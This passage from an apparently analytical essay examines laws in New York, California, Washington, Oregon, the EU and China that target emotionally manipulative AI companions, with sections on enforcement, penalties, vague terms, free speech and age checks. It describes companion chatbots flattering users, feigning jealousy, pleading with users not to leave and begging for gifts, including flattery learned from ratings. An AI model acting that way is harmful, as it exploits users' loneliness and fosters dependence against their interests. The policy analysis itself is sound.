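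The company's motive doesn't affect any of these steps. The attorney general wouldn't need Juno's system prompt or A/B tests, though both would help show that jealousy was a feature of the product rather than a single odd reply.

S9051B permits Juno to send the same message to a 30-year-old man who has passed an age check. He gets only the notice that Juno isn't human. If he hasn't passed a check, the message is unlawful even though he is an adult. New York therefore gives adults the same protection as children until they prove their age.

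Washington's law would probably also cover the message to the girl, because it imitates a romantic partnership, if the company knew she was a minor or aimed Juno at minors. The law would not protect the man.

### Bans on harmful effects

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025 and protects adults. It forbids AI systems from using purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also forbids exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely.

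The distortion can be either the objective of the technique or its effect, and under the Act's preamble the company need not have intended the harm. A company could still argue that flattery that emerged from training was not "purposefully" manipulative. The harm requirement is probably the larger obstacle. One jealous question from Juno to an adult in Dublin would hardly qualify. Months of such questions might, if they led him to leave his family or spend his savings on gifts, but he would have to show that Juno's behaviour had caused this.

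A law that bans manipulation based on its effects can cover tactics that lawmakers did not think to list, while still allowing harmless role-play. But regulators can act only when serious harm has occurred or is likely, and most of the effects found in research so far are less serious than that. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, for example, plainly does not cover a plea that keeps someone chatting for another minute.

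EU consumer law may cover some smaller harms. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders from telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. A character that begs for a gift makes a similar appeal, although it has no livelihood. The directive's general rules on misleading and aggressive practices also protect adults and don't require proof of intent, but they concern decisions about buying or using a product, not emotional dependence itself. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address dark patterns and addictive design more directly.

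In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like AI services that would have protected adults from dependence itself. Providers could not have made it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. They would have had to let people leave an emotional companion easily and without obstruction, and remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. An inspector could test the rule about leaving by trying to end a conversation, but the rule about design goals depends on what the company intended. Because the rules were a draft, they are better evidence of what Chinese regulators were worried about than of what companies must do.

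### Enforcement so far

In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had no effective age checks although it claimed to exclude minors. This is the best-known fine against a companion company, but it was not for emotional manipulation, and Luka could have complied with all of these rules and still sold a companion that pleaded with adults to stay.

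The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, has also looked at companion apps. In January 2025, three advocacy groups, including the Tech Justice Law Project, asked it to investigate Replika for deceptive marketing and for design that encouraged emotional dependence. Later that year, consumer groups complained about chatbots that posed as therapists on Character.AI and Meta's apps. The FTC doesn't have to act on such complaints.

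The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes how public scrutiny led the FTC and Congress to investigate. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they measure harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The orders could produce internal records of why a company kept a trait, which outsiders lack. But they are part of an industry study and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

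Private lawsuits have gone further. In October 2024, Megan Garcia, the mother of the Florida teenager who killed himself, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her lawyers argued that the chatbot was a defective product and that the defendants were negligent. Neither claim requires proof that the defendants meant to hurt her son. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case proceed.

Character.AI and Google settled this and several other cases about minors in January 2026 without announcing the terms. A month later, the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* cited the settlements in support of S9051. The settlements may have helped the families, but they left no ruling on whether a possessive character is a defective product. They are weak evidence that the companies would have lost, since businesses also settle cases they might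 win.

States are increasingly suing under their general consumer laws, which cover adults. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI for hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Liability under these laws usually depends on whether a practice was unfair or misleading, so a state may not have to prove that anyone intended to manipulate users. It still has to persuade a court that a character's declaration of love misled somebody, which will be difficult if the app displays a clear AI notice.

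### Penalties and revenue

Character.AI earned $5.3 million in August 2026. The table shows how many penalties or awards of damages would equal that month's revenue.

| Law | Amount | Number equal to one month's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B | Up to $25,000 per violation | 212 |
| California SB 1119, intentional | Up to $15,000 per affected child | 353 |
| California SB 1119, negligent | Up to $5,000 per affected child | 1,060 |
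| Oregon SB 1546 and California SB 243 | At least $1,000 per violation, in a successful private suit | 5,300 |

These amounts could easily exceed what a trait earns. In the earlier example, a needy character that cut churn from 10% to 8% raised a subscriber's value by about $24. A $25,000 penalty would cancel that gain if the company had more than about a 0.1% chance of paying it for each such subscriber. For Oregon's $1,000, the chance would have to be above 2.4%.

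The same penalty can be severe for one company and minor for another, depending on revenue. In California, negligent violations affecting 10,000 children could cost a company up to $50 million. That is more than nine months of Character.AI's revenue at the August rate, but only about fifty days of the 2025 income from Grok and X subscriptions. Italy's fine was nearly a third of Replika's estimated yearly subscription revenue, a severe penalty for a small firm, although the grounds for the fine had little to do with attachment.

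The maximum fine for violating Article 5 of the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. In New York, the attorney general can also ask a court to take away the profits from a violation and order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. Losing a model could cost a company more than the fine. In Washington, a violation also counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets people sue for their actual losses and legal fees. A court may triple the damages up to a limit.

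How well these laws deter companies depends at least as much on the chance of having to pay as on the amount. Conversations are private, and a child who enjoys a companion's praise is unlikely to report it. Under SB 1119, a child can sue over emotional harm only if it amounts to serious emotional distress, which rules out most cases of ordinary clinginess.

California will require independent audits from 2029, which should make violations more likely to be detected. But companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI earns about $64 million a year at its August rate, and all companion apps together earn about $600 million a year on mobile devices at their early-2026 pace. Probably no dedicated companion company will face an audit before 2032. The audits will mostly apply to large firms such as OpenAI, for which companionship is a sideline.

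### Vague terms and free speech

S9051B bans "flattery" to minors without defining it. Gluck told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) repeats two examples from Gluck's organisation, the Future of Privacy Forum. A chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" may be offering encouragement or illegal flattery. If a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a chocolate bar the next, S9051B may prohibit the chatbot from taking the allergy into account.

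The peanut example shows a serious flaw in New York's law. California's SB 1119 avoids it by exempting information needed for a child's safety from the bill's limits on memory. SB 1119 also leaves room for ordinary kindness by defining flattery as praise that is excessive for the context. Some vagueness is unavoidable, because a precise list of forbidden phrases would be easy to evade. New York's attorney general can clarify the law's terms by regulation, and would be wise to do so before suing anyone for violating them.

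Legislators could also narrow the ban by requiring proof of purpose, as Washington's law does for excessive praise. That would protect a well-meaning tutor, but also most companies whose chatbots learned from ratings to flatter, and it would reward companies that avoid writing down their reasons. California's approach is a better compromise because companies can be penalized regardless of intent, which affects only the size of the penalty.

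Business groups also object to the scope of these laws. The Business Council (2026), a New York employers' association, complained that an early version of S9051 would cover every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface. The final law renames these tools but defines them in much the same way. Narrower wording would exempt homework helpers, but a definition limited to products sold as companions would not protect people who form relationships with ChatGPT.

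Industry objections narrowed California's SB 1119. An earlier version's definition of harm included "severe or reasonably foreseeable" psychological harm, and the state's chamber of commerce objected to it (CalChamber, 2026). The enacted text reads "severe and reasonably foreseeable", so mild but predictable distress no longer counts.

Courts could strike down some of these rules on free-speech grounds. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, thinks New York's vague language raises First Amendment problems. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content, and a ban on expressing personal opinions to minors is hard to describe any other way. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, although the state argued that the games harmed them.

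States can reply that they are regulating how a product behaves and preventing deception in trade. The trial judge in Garcia's case was not yet prepared, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, though other judges may disagree. Disclosure rules and bans on begging for money seem the easiest to defend, because governments have long regulated sales practices. A narrow ban on guilt-tripping minors who try to leave also has a reasonable chance of being upheld. New York's ban on opinions looks the most vulnerable, but the law allows a court to strike it out and keep the rest.

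Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a presidential order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on First Amendment grounds. The order can't override state laws as an act of Congress could, but the prospect of a lawsuit might make states more cautious.

### Age checks and the loss of comfort

Any law that treats minors differently has to establish who is a minor, so adults in New York will have to prove their age before a chatbot can flatter them or claim to have feelings. Some will reasonably dislike giving a companion company their identity documents. S9051B limits this intrusion by requiring companies to offer more than one way to prove age, including at least one that doesn't depend on government identification or keeps the user anonymous. Companies must also normally delete the information straight after the check.

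Teenagers can get around weaker age checks by lying. California lets companies avoid collecting more data if they give all users the protections it requires for children. Few companion AI companies are likely to choose this, because their adult customers would lose the romance they pay for.

The objection that these laws take comfort away from lonely people is harder to answer. IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate* suggests that such bills in many ways "seek to regulate loneliness". In a survey by the research organisation RAND, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had used chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*), and some of them may have nobody else to ask.

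Washington's and Oregon's laws mostly allow that help. A chatbot there can listen to a sad teenager and offer advice, as long as it doesn't act hurt when she leaves. New York's S9051B goes much further. It lets a chatbot respond to sadness that a child mentions, but the chatbot may not ask about her feelings unprompted, follow up the next day on what she confided or imply any personal relationship. In a statement quoted by Yanes, Hochul objected to chatbots "pretending to be their friend or more", so the state evidently wants to stop chatbots from acting as children's friends at all, not just from abusing that role.

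There is little evidence to support such a broad ban. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found no lasting emotional benefit from a relationship-seeking chatbot, so New York's teenagers may not lose much under the ban. But the trial also found no noticeable harm to emotional health, and it included no minors. The case is much stronger for banning pleas when a user says goodbye and requests for gifts to save the relationship, because a companion can comfort someone without either. That case applies to adults too, and banning those tactics for everyone would require no age check.
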